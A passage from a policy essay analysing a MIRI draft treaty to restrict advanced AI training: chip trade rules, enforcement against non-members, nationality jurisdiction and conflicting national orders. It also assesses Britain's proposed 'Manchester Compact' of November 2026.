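The new treaty organization would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to non-members. Even ordinary processors would need its permission before going to a non-member if they were made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process. These rules would give countries a powerful reason to join, but they would also affect phones and other everyday products, much as the American controls on Huawei do.

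The draft lets non-members rent chips inside member states and relies on monitoring to make sure they do not use them for forbidden training, though its commentary suggests banning such rentals as a further step. MIRI has separately proposed that members refuse to import AI services from countries outside the agreement. That could affect the Beijing company through its German customers, but it would not affect the Shanghai laboratory.

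If China joined the draft treaty, it would have to stop the Shanghai laboratory under Chinese law, and no other state would need to claim jurisdiction. The draft also makes violations easier to prove, because members would treat any unauthorized training above the limit as an attempt to create superintelligence. A single state would have trouble imposing that presumption on foreigners, but a government can accept it for activities in its own territory.

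If China stayed outside, the treaty could not bind it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would not have to enforce the ban against non-members, but would have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to enforce it. The draft would also permit members to sabotage or attack a facility as a last resort. Members could promise not to treat one another's attacks as aggression, but they could not waive China's right under the UN Charter to be free from the unlawful use of force. The draft relies on the right of self-defense, but it is highly doubtful that this right covers an attack on a laboratory whose model does not yet exist.

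The draft agreement only partly answers the objection about consent. Brazil could choose whether to join, but the United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that runs the agreement. Any amendment those two agreed on would bind Brazil without its approval. Brazil could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its larger clusters of AI chips. Giving other members a vote on amendments would make the agreement slower to change, but would give it a better claim to bind them.

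### Citizens abroad and conflicting orders

A researcher from a member state could move to a country outside the treaty and continue forbidden work there. The nationality principle lets the researcher's own government prohibit this. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires its members to apply their criminal laws against chemical weapons to their citizens anywhere in the world.

The MIRI draft is less explicit. It forbids members to assist prohibited research by funding it, teaching it or supplying chips, and MIRI says these duties "travel with people and organizations". But the articles require each government to stop the research only within its jurisdiction and do not expressly require it to prosecute citizens abroad. An express duty to do so would have a firm legal basis and be easy to add. It could keep American or Dutch engineers, but not Chinese ones, from helping the Shanghai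 laboratory.

A treaty also needs a rule for companies that receive contradictory orders. Suppose Malaysia and the United States both join, and Malaysia approves a training run that BIS forbids. Under the MIRI draft, a government that receives a complaint from another must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and the council can then decide whether there was a violation. That may resolve the dispute between governments, but the draft has no rule for whose order the data center should follow in the meantime.

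A better clause would require members to accept one approval from the treaty organization in place of separate national licenses. If governments gave conflicting orders about a dangerous training run, the stricter order could apply for a few days while they consulted. After that, the decision of the state hosting the data center could prevail unless the organization overruled it. An operator that followed this procedure would have a defense in every member state. Non-members could still punish it, so the clause would not have helped a Singaporean operator sued in China unless both countries had joined.

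### The British proposal of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes the G20 will agree to during Britain's 2027 presidency of the group. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and be kept from bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards for discussion.

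The announcement does not include a limit on training, trade rules for non-members, duties covering citizens abroad or a procedure for conflicting orders. These omissions are understandable at this stage because each item would make agreement harder. Britain also intends to seek international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham therefore has a weaker example to offer than the United States had when it asked others to copy its foreign bribery law.

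Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which endorsed the exchange of tax information before there was a detailed standard for it. A political statement would not bind them as a treaty does or fully satisfy Criddle's requirement of consent. But if the Compact led to precise standards that governments wrote into their own laws, an American condition on chips in São Paulo could enforce a limit that Brazil had also chosen.
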